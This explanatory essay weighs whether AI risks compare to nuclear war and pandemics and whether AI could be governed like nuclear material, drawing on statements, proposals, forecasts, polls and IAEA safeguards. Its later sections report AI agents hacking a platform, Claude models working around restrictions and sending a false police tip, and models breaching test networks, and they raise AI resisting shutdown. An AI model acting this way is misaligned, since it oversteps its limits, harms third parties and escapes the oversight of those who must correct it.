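# Are AI risks comparable to nuclear war and pandemics, and should they be governed the same way?

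## What the 2023 statement said and what has been proposed

Since 2023, scientists, companies and governments have argued over whether artificial intelligence (AI) is a danger comparable to nuclear war and pandemics, and whether states should control it in a similar way. The argument took its present shape on 30 May 2023, when the Center for AI Safety (CAIS) published its *Statement on AI Risk*, a single sentence signed by hundreds of AI researchers and executives. CAIS is an American non-profit that does research and advocacy on large-scale risks from AI. Some signatories, and some people who did not sign, also want international bodies for AI like those that oversee nuclear technology.

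Three existing arrangements come up often in this debate. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), founded in 1957, promotes peaceful nuclear technology and inspects for diversion of nuclear material to weapons. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), in force since 1970, limits which states may have nuclear weapons. The Biological Weapons Convention (BWC), in force since 1975, bans biological weapons but has no inspection system. Because the rules for nuclear and biological dangers differ so much, and none of the three arrangements covers natural pandemics, anyone who wants AI governed "the same way" has to say which regime to copy.

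### The sentence and who signed it

The full statement reads, "Mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority ..." In a short preamble, CAIS said that people found it difficult to voice concern about the most severe risks, and that it wanted to make it common knowledge how many experts took them seriously.

Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, who shared the 2018 Turing Award for their work on deep learning, headed the list of signatories. The chief executives of three leading AI companies followed: Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Dario Amodei of Anthropic. Other signatories included Angela Kane, a former UN High Representative for Disarmament Affairs, and professors at Tsinghua University and the Chinese Academy of Sciences. Yann LeCun of Meta, the third winner of the 2018 award, did not sign, as DW's *Top AI executives warn of 'risk of extinction'*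 (2023) noted, and neither did any of Meta's leaders.

The statement does little more than rank priorities. A signatory could think nuclear war far more likely than extinction by AI and still sign, because extinction would be worse or because hardly anyone was working to prevent it. The comparison is also uneven, since it sets extinction from AI beside pandemics and nuclear war in general, most versions of which would leave survivors. The statement does not mention an agency, a treaty or inspectors, and DW pointed out the day it was released that the signatories had not described the risks, suggested a remedy or named anyone responsible for one.

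The statement contained so little that people who disagreed about most other things could sign it. Altman signed while running a company that was trying to build AI far beyond human ability. Emilia Javorsky also signed, and her employer, the Future of Life Institute, had just called for a six-month pause on training more powerful systems.

The Center for AI Safety (CAIS) went well beyond the statement in its *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023), whose headline put the risk "on Scale with Nuclear War". Dan Hendrycks, the center's director, said in the release that the world had successfully cooperated to reduce nuclear risks and that future AI systems called for "the same level of effort". He also wanted institutions in place early but did not specify which ones. Signing the one-sentence statement did not mean endorsing these claims about the size of the danger and the success of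 past diplomacy.

### From a shared priority to shared controls

To get from the CAIS statement to an agency with inspectors takes an argument that the signatories did not give. Written out, it has four premises:

1. AI could cause harm on the scale of nuclear war or a severe pandemic.
2. That harm would cross borders.
3. Outsiders can identify the dangerous activity and check whether it is going on.
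4. Rival states would accept the checks.

If all four premises are true, there is a good case for governing AI globally in something like the way the world governs nuclear technology. Premises 1 and 2 form the risk claim, which is about what AI could do. Premises 3 and 4 form the governance claim, which is about verification, or how parties to an agreement check that the others are keeping it.

A person can hold either claim without the other. Biological weapons pose a grave risk without matching controls. Governments agreed to ban them as a threat to everyone, but no inspectors enforce the ban. Plane crashes, by contrast, don't threaten humanity, but states accept common civil aviation standards from an international body because they want one another's aircraft to be safe.

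The two claims also need different evidence. Doubts about inspection don't reduce the danger. If AI could kill millions of people and nobody could tell who was building it, that would be a reason for more alarm and for considering other remedies, such as better defences. Similarly, a perfect method of tracking AI hardware would not be evidence that AI is dangerous.

### The agencies proposed in 2023

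*The world needs an international agency for artificial intelligence*, the first of the main proposals, appeared in The Economist in April 2023, before the CAIS statement. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and AI entrepreneur, and Anka Reuel, then a doctoral student in computer science at Stanford, warned mostly of dangers more immediate than extinction, such as cybercrime, newly designed toxins and a flood of misinformation before the 2024 American election. They attributed the idea of a long-term risk to humanity to "others", who "speculate".

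Marcus and Reuel called for the immediate creation of a "global, neutral, non-profit" International Agency for AI, supported by governments, big business and society, according to The Decoder's *Researchers and Google CEO call for global regulation of AI*. They drew on the history of the internet as much as on that of any weapon. Engineers' early choices about privacy and anonymity had lasted, and Marcus and Reuel thought more forethought might have reduced trolling. This argument for international governance would hold even if the 2023 statement's claim about risk were entirely wrong. It also supports a milder institution, since a neutral non-profit would require much less of rival states than a treaty inspectorate would.

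On 22 May 2023, eight days before the CAIS statement, OpenAI leaders Altman, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever published *Governance of superintelligence*. They wrote that the world would probably need an inspectorate, "something like an IAEA", for efforts to build superintelligence, by which they meant future systems dramatically more capable than even human-level general AI. They thought it conceivable that within ten years AI would exceed expert skill in most fields and do as much productive work as one of today's largest corporations.

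The agency that OpenAI's leaders proposed would have authority over any project above a set threshold of capability or of resources such as compute, the processing power used to train and run AI models. It could inspect systems, require audits, test for compliance with safety standards, limit how widely companies deploy their systems, and set security requirements. Tracking compute and energy use would help it find the projects it should examine. Companies could begin by adopting parts of the regime voluntarily, and individual countries could follow. OpenAI's leaders also suggested coordinating the leading developers through either a joint project under major governments or an agreed limit on how fast frontier capability may grow each year.

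OpenAI's "Governance of superintelligence" proposed that an international agency focus on existential risk and leave questions such as what an AI may say to individual countries. Companies and open-source projects could develop models below a capability threshold without licences or audits. OpenAI's own products at the time fell below that threshold, because the essay judged the risks of existing systems to be in line with those of other internet technologies.

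This essay argues against trying to stop superintelligence because the cost of building it falls every year and the number of builders is rising rapidly, so a ban would take "something like a global surveillance regime" and might fail even then. But an agency that must find every project above a threshold faces the same problem. If tracking compute and energy can catch everyone who ought to submit to an audit, it is hard to see why it could not catch everyone who breaks a ban. The better argument for inspection over prohibition is that a state may let inspectors into a programme that it would refuse to close.

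The fullest survey of the options is *International Institutions for Advanced AI* (Ho, Barnhart and colleagues, July 2023). The group included Bengio, several scholars of international relations, and staff of Google DeepMind and OpenAI. They started with the jobs an international body might do, then looked for precedents, and arrived at four models.

| Model | What it would do | Precedents | Main difficulties |
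|---|---|---|---|
| Commission on Frontier AI | Build expert consensus on opportunities and risks | Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change | Little existing research to assess; political pressure |
| Advanced AI Governance Organization | Set safety standards, help states apply them, possibly monitor compliance | IAEA; International Civil Aviation Organization; Financial Action Task Force, which works against money laundering | Slow standard-setting; persuading states to join; deciding which systems to cover |
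| Frontier AI Collaborative | Develop or buy advanced AI and spread access to it | Gavi, the Vaccine Alliance; the IAEA's nuclear fuel bank; the Atomic Development Authority proposed after the Second World War | Spreading dangerous capabilities along with useful ones |
| AI Safety Project | Carry out technical safety research on a large scale | The physics laboratory CERN; the fusion project ITER | Getting access to companies' models; drawing researchers away from the companies |

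Only the Governance Organization resembles what people usually mean by an "IAEA for AI", and even there inspection is one option among several. Ho and colleagues describe options that vary in how intrusive they are. In the least intrusive, states report on themselves, as they do under the Paris Agreement on climate. In the middle, a body checks whether each country has adopted and enforces good rules, as happens with aviation and money-laundering standards. In the most intrusive, inspectors detect and visit large data centres. This resembles nuclear safeguards, the accounting and inspections the IAEA uses to check that nuclear material stays in peaceful use. Ho and colleagues warn that states will find it harder to agree on more intrusive monitoring.

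The middle of the scale deserves more attention than it usually gets. Many states follow the Financial Action Task Force's standards without being full members because they see a benefit in doing so. States also close their airspace to flights from jurisdictions without international aviation certification. Ho and colleagues suggest that countries could similarly refuse to import AI from jurisdictions that lack certification. This would put pressure on a reluctant government without inspections on its territory, but it would do little about a state that builds a dangerous system for its own military and doesn't export it.

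The IAEA writes safeguards and carries out inspections, but it also has a duty to promote nuclear research and share its benefits. The 2023 debate mostly focused on the first role, and OpenAI's leaders proposed inspections without promotion. In *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, Belfield (2024), a researcher at Cambridge, proposed an agency that would both check on the development of frontier AI (the most capable general-purpose models of the day) and spread access to it. Belfield also added an incentive that OpenAI's proposal lacked. Under a "Secure Chips Agreement", only states with certified regulation could import the most advanced AI chips, much as the nuclear bargain ties access to good behaviour.

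UN Secretary-General António Guterres soon backed the idea of a nuclear-style agency, according to the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, and the idea has persisted. *We can't wait for an AI crisis before taking action* (Chesterman and Hall, 2026) urged governments to use UN meetings in Geneva in July 2026 to begin building a global AI agency. Amodei, one of the original signatories, wrote in a 2026 essay that developers must slow the pace at which they improve AI. *AIpocalypse Now* (Ferguson, 2026) quotes the essay with some scorn. Amodei wanted coordination with authoritarian governments "to the extent this is possible", which leaves the fourth premise unresolved.

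### Tegmark and the Future of Life Institute

Max Tegmark, a physicist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, is president of the Future of Life Institute, an American non-profit that focuses on AI, biotechnology and nuclear weapons. He compares AI with the bomb to convey the size of the danger. In a 2025 debate, published by Shapira as *Max Tegmark vs. Dean Ball*, he called superintelligence "vastly more powerful in terms of the downside than hydrogen bombs". His models for governing AI, however, are mostly the civilian regulators of reactors, aircraft and medicines.

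*Written Statement of Dr. Max Tegmark* (Tegmark, 2023), prepared for the US Senate's AI forum in October 2023, uses the 1979 partial meltdown of a reactor at Three Mile Island to argue that weak regulation can ruin an industry. Tegmark argued that proper oversight could probably have prevented the accident, and that because of the backlash the United States authorised no new nuclear plants for more than thirty years. The accident plainly harmed the industry, but American utilities had been cancelling reactors because of cost and weak demand well before 1979.

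Tegmark therefore proposed a licensing system. Independent auditors would examine highly capable models before release, and developers would have to prove them suitable. Anyone acquiring large amounts of computing hardware would have to register. The government would not license systems beyond human control until adequate safeguards existed. In the 2025 debate he compared this with the law on nuclear reactors. He said a company must show by calculation that it expects less than one meltdown in 10,000 years before it may build a reactor.

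Tegmark has asked AI companies for a similar calculation. The Guardian's *AI firms warned to calculate threat of super intelligence* (2025) reported that he compared it to the physicist Arthur Compton's work before the first nuclear test, and that he estimated a 90% probability that a highly advanced AI would pose an existential threat. Compton could start from measured nuclear reactions, but nobody has a comparable theory of advanced AI. Tegmark's demand that companies show their working is therefore easier to justify than his 90% estimate.

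Dean Ball, a former White House adviser who opposed Tegmark in the debate, criticized the proposed regulator more than the claims about risk. He argued that aviation authorities certify turbines and alloys against known standards, but no one knows what the equivalent affirmative proof would be for a system that can do almost anything. He also argued that industries that fear competition from AI would use a regulator with such broad powers against it. Yet according to Shapira's transcript, Ball conceded that lawsuits cannot deal with a catastrophe costing more than any company owns, and that such extreme cases are a classic reason for public policy. The disagreement is largely over the downsides of regulation, which the four premises don't cover.

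Tegmark's colleague Javorsky had signed the CAIS statement but rejected the nuclear model outright. In *Treat AI Like a Biological Weapon, Not a Nuclear One*, she argued that the nuclear arms race put speed before safety and left the public afraid even of nuclear power stations. In biology, by contrast, Cold War rivals agreed in the BWC that certain weapons were in nobody's interest, and a careful, productive industry grew up alongside the ban. This comparison gives the treaty too much credit, because the caution Javorsky admires in drug development comes largely from national regulators and professional norms, and the BWC gives states no way to check on one another.

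Tegmark's licences and Javorsky's norms can both begin in one country without a rival's consent, which makes them easier to start than an international inspectorate. But they do little about the cross-border harm in the second premise, because an American licence does not bind a laboratory elsewhere. The institute has since moved towards prohibition. In an October 2025 statement, it called for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is strong public support and broad scientific consensus that it can be done safely. Miotti (2026) pressed governments for a ban again in September 2026, in *Governments Must Prohibit Superintelligent AI While We Still Can*.

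### Sunak and the Bletchley summit

Within five months of the CAIS statement, Rishi Sunak, then British prime minister, quoted it in full in *Prime Minister's speech on AI* (Sunak, 2023), a week before hosting the first global summit on AI safety. He placed loss of control over AI among "the most unlikely but extreme cases", told listeners not to lose sleep over it, and said some experts thought it would never happen. But he argued that leaders had a duty to act because the consequences would be so serious and so many of the technology's own developers were warning about it.

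Britain's answer was "not to rush to regulate", because Sunak saw no way to write sensible laws for something nobody yet fully understood. He announced a government institute to test new AI models and proposed an international panel of experts modelled on the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change. In the terms of Ho and colleagues, he chose the commission over an inspectorate like the IAEA. His position was consistent, even if one could call it timid, because he accepted a version of the risk claim but thought it too early to act on the governance claim.

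Twenty-eight countries, including the United States and China, and the European Union then agreed on *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023). They recognised a potential for "serious, even catastrophic, harm, either deliberate or unintentional" from the most capable models, and were especially concerned about cybersecurity and biotechnology. They also agreed that many of the risks were "inherently international in nature". The declaration contains the second premise almost word for word and a softer form of the first. It does not contain the words "extinction", "pandemic" or "nuclear".

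The governments promised little on controls. They agreed to cooperate through "existing international fora and other relevant initiatives", build a shared scientific understanding of the risks, and develop their own policies, which might differ with national circumstances. They encouraged developers to be open about their plans for measuring and reducing dangerous capabilities. They did not set a threshold, create an agency or grant any inspection rights.

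At the close of the summit, Sunak announced that every country present had backed the scientific report led by Bengio (*Prime Minister's speech at the AI Safety Summit*, 2023). A narrower group, made up of AI companies and what Sunak called "like-minded governments", agreed to test new models before their release.

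## Whether the risks are similar in size and kind

The governments at Bletchley agreed that AI could do catastrophic harm, but they did not estimate its scale or likelihood. Calling AI "comparable" to nuclear war and pandemics could mean that it could kill as many people, that it is as likely to do so, that the evidence is as good, or that the harm would come about in a similar way. The comparison is strongest for the worst-case death toll and weakest for the evidence.

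### Death tolls and the evidence for them

Gary Marcus wanted an international AI agency in 2023, but he does not think AI is as dangerous as nuclear war. In September 2026, after Senator Bernie Sanders called the danger from AI "probably greater", Marcus (2026) replied in *Sam Altman says trust me* that a nuclear war would kill hundreds of millions of people by standard estimates. He wrote that Covid-19 killed 19 to 36 million, counting unexplained deaths as well as the roughly 8 million confirmed ones. He gave no figure for AI because he considers such claims "mere speculation".

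If "hundreds of millions" means 300 million, the war would kill just under 4% of the eight billion people alive, between 8 and 16 times as many as Covid-19 killed. Extinction, the worst case for AI, would kill about 27 times as many people as the war. If it can happen at all, it is a far larger risk in scale than either of Marcus's examples.

Marcus makes a better point about evidence. Nobody can calculate a historical rate of catastrophe for AI, whereas estimates for nuclear war draw on Hiroshima and Nagasaki, weapons tests and counts of warheads. Pandemics have an even longer record. In a summary of a 2022 forecasting tournament, Williams reports that teams most often put the historical rate of pathogens killing over 1% of humanity within five years at 0.3% to 0.35% a year. That rate would imply a 20% to 24% chance by 2100, though most forecasters gave lower estimates because of modern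 medicine.

However, the nuclear figure is also uncertain. Lili Xia and colleagues (2022), in *Global food insecurity and famine*, estimated that more than five billion people could die after a war between the United States and Russia, mostly from hunger, because soot from burning cities would block sunlight. Whether the estimate is 300 million or five billion depends largely on models of smoke and harvests, and there has been no such war to check them against.

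A lack of precedent also limits confidence in low estimates. In June 1945, there were no recorded deaths from nuclear weapons. Without a calculation like Compton's for AI, neither Sanders's "probably greater" nor Marcus's upper limit has a good basis. Marcus grants for the sake of argument that misuse of AI might cause another Covid-19, and says that this would still be an order of magnitude less than a nuclear war. But Covid-19 is a poor guide to the harm that a pathogen designed to kill might do. He also expects that most of the world would by then support closing or even bombing data centres, but that would help only if people traced the harm to AI in time.

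### How the harm would happen

A nuclear war starts when leaders decide to launch, perhaps because of a false alarm, and its fallout and famine may cross borders. Unlike a bomb, a pathogen multiplies, and once loose it can spread without anyone's decision. That makes it a poor weapon for most purposes, and many of the forecasters Williams describes doubted that a state would want a weapon it couldn't aim.

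AI could cause harm in several of the same ways as nuclear weapons and pathogens. People could use it deliberately for sabotage or to design weapons, or a badly tested system could cause an accident. Software can also copy itself from machine to machine, somewhat as a virus spreads. But an AI system that works against the people who made it has no real parallel in the other two cases. A pathogen can evolve resistance to a drug, but it can't read a containment plan and act to defeat it, as an AI system might.

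The categories also overlap. Hadshar's summary of the same tournament's arguments about AI lists bioweapons and nuclear weapons among the ways forecasters thought AI might kill on a large scale. An AI-designed plague would count as both an AI disaster and a pandemic, so adding the three risks together may count some deaths twice. Better vaccines would also reduce part of the danger from AI.

Some forecasters thought that killing everyone would be very hard because millions of people live in remote places, and an AI system would have little reason to make the effort to reach them. This is a good argument that extinction is unlikely, but it doesn't apply to a disaster that kills one person in ten.

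### Forecasts for all three risks

Hadshar and Williams describe the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which ran from June to October 2022. The Forecasting Research Institute recruited 80 experts and 89 "superforecasters", people with a proven record on short-range questions. Participants made forecasts alone, then debated in teams and revised them, with prizes for persuasive reasoning. Nobody can check forecasts about 2100 for decades, so on long-range questions the organisers rewarded participants for predicting each other's forecasts.

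The table gives median forecasts for the period up to 2100. A "catastrophe" meant the death of more than 10% of humanity within five years, and "extinction" meant fewer than 5,000 survivors. Neither Covid-19 nor a war that killed 300 million people would count as a catastrophe. The nuclear specialists' figure comes from readers' discussion of the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"*.

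| Cause | Catastrophe (superforecasters) | Extinction (superforecasters) | Extinction (specialists in that risk) |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI | 2.13% | 0.38% | 3% |
| Nuclear war | 4% | 0.074% | 0.55% |
| Natural and engineered pathogens | 1.8% | 0.012% | 1.01% |

The superforecasters thought nuclear war almost twice as likely as AI to cause a catastrophe, but AI about five times as likely to cause extinction. If every catastrophe short of extinction killed exactly 10% of eight billion people, their medians would imply about 44 million expected deaths from AI by 2100, 37 million from nuclear war and 15 million from pathogens. The AI specialists put the chance of an AI catastrophe at 12%, and the same calculation with their medians gives more than 300 million expected deaths from AI. Combining medians in this way is crude, but expected deaths from AI and nuclear war are in the same range even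 on the estimates of the superforecasters, the more sceptical group.

Participants also said how they would allocate money and researchers, which is closer to the CAIS statement's claim about priorities. Both groups gave AI the largest share of an extra $10,000 and of 100 extra researchers. When they imagined dividing $50 billion in a world that spent nothing on any of these risks, the superforecasters ended up putting nuclear war first. Hadshar attributes this difference to the superforecasters' view that AI was underfunded at the margin.

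There are good reasons not to rely heavily on these numbers. Only seven specialists in biological risk gave the final estimate for pathogens. About 42% of the experts, but only 9% of the superforecasters, had attended an effective altruism meetup, and that movement pays unusual attention to extinction. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) report in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* that four months of argument hardly changed either group's views. In a separate survey of the public, asking for odds instead of percentages lowered estimates of extinction risk by a factor of about a million. Experts are probably less sensitive to how the question is asked, but nobody knows by how much.

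The organisers have since checked the short-range forecasts. By mid-2025 they had answers to 38 of the 172 questions, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*. The institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* found that superforecasters and experts did about equally well overall. Both groups underestimated progress in AI. On average, superforecasters had given the AI outcomes that occurred a probability of 9.7%, and experts 24.6%, according to Longterm Wiki, a machine-written reference site.

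That error matters because the superforecasters' estimates of the risk depended on how fast they expected AI to improve. Those who answered a follow-up survey had put the risk of extinction from AI at 0.225%. They raised it to 1% on the assumption that AI able to replace human labour cheaply would arrive by 2070. If they underestimated the pace of progress, then by their own reasoning they also underestimated the risk. But people who misjudged the pace of the technology may also have misjudged its effects. All of them finished forecasting before OpenAI released ChatGPT.

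### What polls can and cannot show

The public ranks AI below nuclear war and pandemics in polls that cover all three. In April 2023, YouGov asked Americans how concerned they were that each of several causes would end the human race. In August 2025, it asked Americans to choose up to three likely causes of extinction from a list (YouGov, *Artificial Intelligence*, 2025). Rethink Priorities' *British Public Perception of Existential Risks* (2024) asked people to name, without a list, the three most likely causes of extinction in the next 100 years.

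| Poll | Answer counted | Nuclear war or weapons | Pandemic | AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| YouGov, US, 2023 | Very or somewhat concerned | 66% | 53% | 46% |
| YouGov, US, 2025 | Chosen among up to three causes | 55% | 26% | 16% |
| Rethink Priorities, UK, 2024 | Named without prompting | 42% | 37% | 9% |

The order is the same each time, but the figure for AI ranges from 9% to 46%. When a pollster mentions AI, many people say it worries them, but far fewer think of it themselves. The 2023 answers were also inconsistent, since only 43% of respondents were concerned about human extinction in general, while 66% were concerned about extinction by nuclear weapons.

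Worry about AI was high in a poll of 2,064 American adults that Politico published in September 2026. According to The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026), 17% thought it "almost certain" that advanced AI could eventually destroy humanity, 20% saw a significant risk and 26% a moderate one. Some 48% wanted a pause in development and 31% wanted it to continue. The reported questions concerned only AI, so we can't use them to judge whether people now worry about AI as much as nuclear war.

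Public opinion on these dangers also varies with the news and with people's politics. The Politico poll came shortly after Jacob Coxon, a researcher, resigned from Anthropic with a public warning about extinction. YouGov found that the share of Britons who named nuclear war as a likely cause of extinction rose from 43% to 61% in 2022, after war broke out in Ukraine. Since 2023, concern about AI ending humanity has risen from 42% to 61% among American liberals but has barely changed among conservatives, according to YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity*. Both groups face the same technology, so the gap between them can't be a measure of the danger.

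Believing in the risk also doesn't mean treating it as a priority. Jain (2026) reports in *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* that 27% of registered voters surveyed in May and June 2026 thought extinction by AI was likely, but only 6% put AI among their top two issues. Polls can show whether governments would have support for acting, but they aren't evidence of how dangerous AI is.

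### LeCun, Mitchell and the case from engineering

Yann LeCun, the best-known scientist to reject the claim that AI gravely threatens humanity, called the idea "preposterously ridiculous" in June 2023 (Taylor, 2023, *Almost half of CEOs fear A.I. could destroy humanity*). He accepted that machines would eventually outsmart people, but thought this was many years off. He argued that such machines would still run in a data centre with an off switch, and that engineers wouldn't build a design they found unsafe.

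LeCun's main argument is an analogy with jet engines. Nobody in 1930 could have explained how to make a turbojet safe, because nobody had built one. In *Yann LeCun*, a TIME interview from his years at Meta, he said that airliners became safe through decades of fine tuning, and that no sane company would have put a thousand people on an untested jet. He expected engineers to build AI systems with fixed objectives that they could not violate. He also argued that intelligence doesn't bring a desire to dominate, giving the example of orangutans, which are clever but have no wish to rule anyone.

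TIME's editors pointed out in a note to the interview that thousands of passengers died in the trial and error behind aviation safety. Aviation could survive those crashes because each one killed a limited number of people and left wreckage that investigators could study. LeCun's analogy works if AI failures also come one at a time and stay small enough to learn from, but people who fear extinction deny that they will. The point about orangutans is also weaker than it sounds, because some of the tournament's forecasters thought an AI system might resist shutdown just to finish its task, even if it had no desire for power.

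Melanie Mitchell, a computer scientist at the Santa Fe Institute, raised a different objection in *We Shouldn't Be Scared by 'Superintelligent A.I.'* (2019). She doubted that a machine could surpass people in general intelligence while lacking the common sense to see that a disastrous reading of its instructions was wrong. This is a fair criticism of stories in which a brilliant machine takes an order too literally. It is a weaker response to the worry that a system might understand what people want but do something else because of how they trained it.

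At the Munk Debate in Toronto on 22 June 2023, Tegmark and Bengio argued for the resolution "AI research and development poses an existential threat", and Mitchell and LeCun argued against it (Munk Debates, *Artificial Intelligence Debate*, 2023). Before the debate, 67% of the audience agreed with the resolution and 33% disagreed, according to *Did Bengio and Tegmark lose a debate about AI x-risk*. The organiser, Munk Debates (2023), reported that only 3% of the audience changed their opinions, while Global Nerdy, a technology blog, put the gain for Mitchell and LeCun at 4%. Mitchell and LeCun won because the side that gains votes wins, but nearly two-thirds of the audience still agreed with the resolution.

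LeCun's position has hardly changed since. In June 2026 he rejected a treaty proposed by the political scientist Francis Fukuyama. In Seoul that October he said that, with proper safety standards, developing AI is safer than building jets (박, 2026, *얀 르쿤 "AI 인류 지배는 공상과학"…개발 속도조절론에 반박*). He argued that AI improves gradually in many fields, so no superhuman system will suddenly appear and take over. He also said that current AI mostly replays existing human knowledge, except in mathematics and software. Software is a large exception, because an AI system needs software skills to break into computers.

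### Present harms and lost benefits

Other critics object to the effects of talking about extinction. In March 2023, Timnit Gebru, Emily Bender, Angelina McMillan-Major and Margaret Mitchell, who wrote a well-known paper on the dangers of language models, responded to the call for a six-month pause. They argued that hypothetical future risks drew attention away from harm companies were already doing, such as exploiting workers, taking people's data and concentrating power.

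Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi ran three online experiments with 10,800 people in total for *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025). Some participants saw headlines about AI as a catastrophic threat. They became more worried about catastrophe but no less worried about AI's present harms, which concerned participants more throughout. This is evidence against the claim that worrying about catastrophe makes the public worry less about present harms. But a survey experiment can't show how legislators divide their limited time or how foundations divide their limited money.

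The complaint that AI catastrophe is a "distraction" may be as much about who sets the agenda as about the risk itself. In *Michael I. Jordan on AI*, an interview with Cerf (2026), Jordan, a pioneer of machine learning, says that superintelligence is a fine topic for science fiction but "very, very harmful" as the dominant discourse. He thinks this discourse also helps companies that want to shape their own regulation. Tobacco companies had motives too, but the evidence on smoking came from elsewhere. Similarly, even if Jordan is right about AI companies' motives, that doesn't settle whether the danger is real.

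Accelerationists, who want AI to advance as fast as possible, worry that caution would deprive people of its benefits. The investor Marc Andreessen argued in *Why AI Will Save the World* (2023) that AI is mathematics and code with no will of its own, and that people who predict doom offer no testable hypothesis. In *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto* later that year, he wrote that slowing AI would lead to deaths that AI could have prevented.

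The argument about lost lives deserves weight even from people who accept the risk claim. A long pause in AI might delay a cure, whereas preventing a pandemic or a nuclear war would not. But the possibility of delayed cures is not evidence that the risk is small, and getting a benefit a few years late is a different kind of loss from extinction. Andreessen's demand for something testable is reasonable, and by 2026 researchers had more to test.

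### The tests and incidents of 2026

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, published some of the clearest evidence on deliberate misuse in *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (December 2026). Both OpenAI models broke into the institute's hardest simulated company network without human help in every run they completed, at a median cost of $168 for GPT-6.2 Astra. An earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, had never succeeded, and no model had beaten the institute's smaller, weakly defended network until April.

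These results make it hard to believe that dangerous abilities are decades away. "Gradually" is also less reassuring when models went from the easy network to the hard one in eight months. But the institute had switched off the models' safeguards, no defenders were fighting back, and a setup error gave the models extra access at the start. And to kill millions of people, an attacker who can break into a company's network would still have to reach something like a power grid or a weapons laboratory and do damage that people couldn't repair in time.

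Evidence about AI acting against its makers' wishes comes from real incidents, such as OpenAI's agents hacking Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, in July 2026. Forlini (2026), in *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction*, reports that LeCun has "zero concerns" about such incidents and is not worried "at all" about extinction. LeCun says the agents did what their operators had asked, and blames "leaky and horribly designed" sandboxes, the closed environments meant to contain them. Jordan also calls the episode bad engineering.

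They may well be right, and the hack can be explained without a machine that hates people. But bad engineering can cause disasters. In 2023, LeCun argued for calm on the grounds that competent engineers would refuse to build unsafe systems, but three years later he was describing one of the leading companies as unable to build a secure box.

Anthropic disclosed further cases in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (October 2026). Its Claude models took unintended actions on real websites, including some that belonged to American government agencies. In most cases the model worked around a restriction when it should have stopped. Anthropic judged the impact minimal and suspended live internet access for its internal evaluations.

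The actions were far from catastrophic. In one, Claude sent a false tip about an unsolved murder to a Philadelphia police site, which marked it as spam. Fortune reported in October 2026 that Anthropic took two months to detect and report the tip. That delay is more worrying than the tip itself, because LeCun's off switch works only if someone knows when to use it.

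## Whether AI can be controlled like nuclear material or pathogens

If Anthropic can be slow to notice what its own models do, an international inspector would find it even harder to track models built by others, perhaps in a country that wanted to hide them. Nuclear inspectors have an easier task because a bomb requires a known minimum amount of scarce material that instruments can detect.

### How nuclear safeguards work

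Under NPT safeguards, a state without nuclear weapons first measures its nuclear material, declares to the IAEA how much it has and where, and submits the design of each facility. Inspectors then check these declarations, a process that *IAEA Safeguards* (2024), an IAEA brochure, compares to a bank audit. They compare a facility's books with the state's reports, then confirm that the material is there by counting and weighing items, measuring radiation and sending samples to a laboratory.

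The IAEA uses seals and cameras to monitor nuclear material between inspectors' visits. A broken seal shows that someone may have opened a container, and some cameras send their pictures directly to the agency's headquarters in Vienna. In 2023 the IAEA had about 26,000 seals and 1,376 cameras in place, and its inspectors made more than 3,100 visits. Inspectors compare buildings with the declared designs and wipe surfaces for dust, because tiny traces can reveal that a plant has handled undeclared material.

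Each year IAEA staff report their conclusions about every state to the agency's 35-nation Board of Governors. If a state breaks its agreement, the Board can report it to the UN Security Council. It has reported Iraq, North Korea, Libya, Iran and Syria, according to the Nuclear Threat Initiative's tutorial *Treaty Verification*.

To judge how much missing nuclear material should alarm inspectors, the IAEA uses a "significant quantity", which its safeguards glossary defines as the approximate amount from which someone might be able to make a bomb. For plutonium, this is 8 kg. For uranium, the agency counts only uranium-235, the isotope that sustains a chain reaction, and the amount is 25 kg in highly enriched uranium (at least 20% uranium-235) or 75 kg in less enriched uranium. The agency estimates that a well-prepared state could turn plutonium metal into bomb parts in 7 to 10 days but would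 need 3 to 12 months for low-enriched uranium, so inspectors must check plutonium more often.

The Nonproliferation Policy Education Center's *Adequacy of IAEA's Safeguards for Achieving Timely Detection* repeats an argument that these figures should be about eight times lower for plutonium and highly enriched uranium. If so, a state could divert enough for a bomb while staying below the current figures. Lowering them would fix that, and they would not need to be lowered again two years later.

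In the IAEA's worst failure, its inspectors concentrated on declared sites and missed a secret Iraqi weapons programme that came to light in 1991. The agency then drew up the Additional Protocol, which gives inspectors more information and access to more places, and 142 states had it in force by mid-2024. Baker (2023) reviewed the record in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* and found no known major failure of this stronger system.

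Even nuclear safeguards, the stronger system, depend on the state letting inspectors in. Iran has kept them out of the nuclear sites that Israel and the United States bombed in June 2025. In November, Murphy (2026) reported in *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume at bombed nuclear sites* that Iran's highly enriched uranium was still unaccounted for. Uranium is about as easy to detect as any dangerous material can be, but inspectors have to get near it to detect it.

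### Chips as AI's fissile material

Specialised chips are the closest thing AI has to fissile material, the enriched uranium or plutonium in a bomb. Sastry, Heim and colleagues made the fullest case for controlling them in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024). Data and algorithms are easy to copy, but chips are physical objects that sellers can withhold and inspectors can count. Training a frontier model takes thousands of them, usually in one large building that draws a lot of power. Sastry and colleagues estimated that fewer than 1 in 400,000 chips produced in 2022 were AI chips for data centres, so controls could exempt ordinary computers.

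The supply chain for AI chips is also narrower than the nuclear one. Each dual-use good that nuclear exporters jointly control has between 6 and 59 manufacturers, whereas some steps in chipmaking depend on a single company. The Taiwanese firm TSMC makes the majority of the most advanced chips, using machines that only the Dutch firm ASML can supply.

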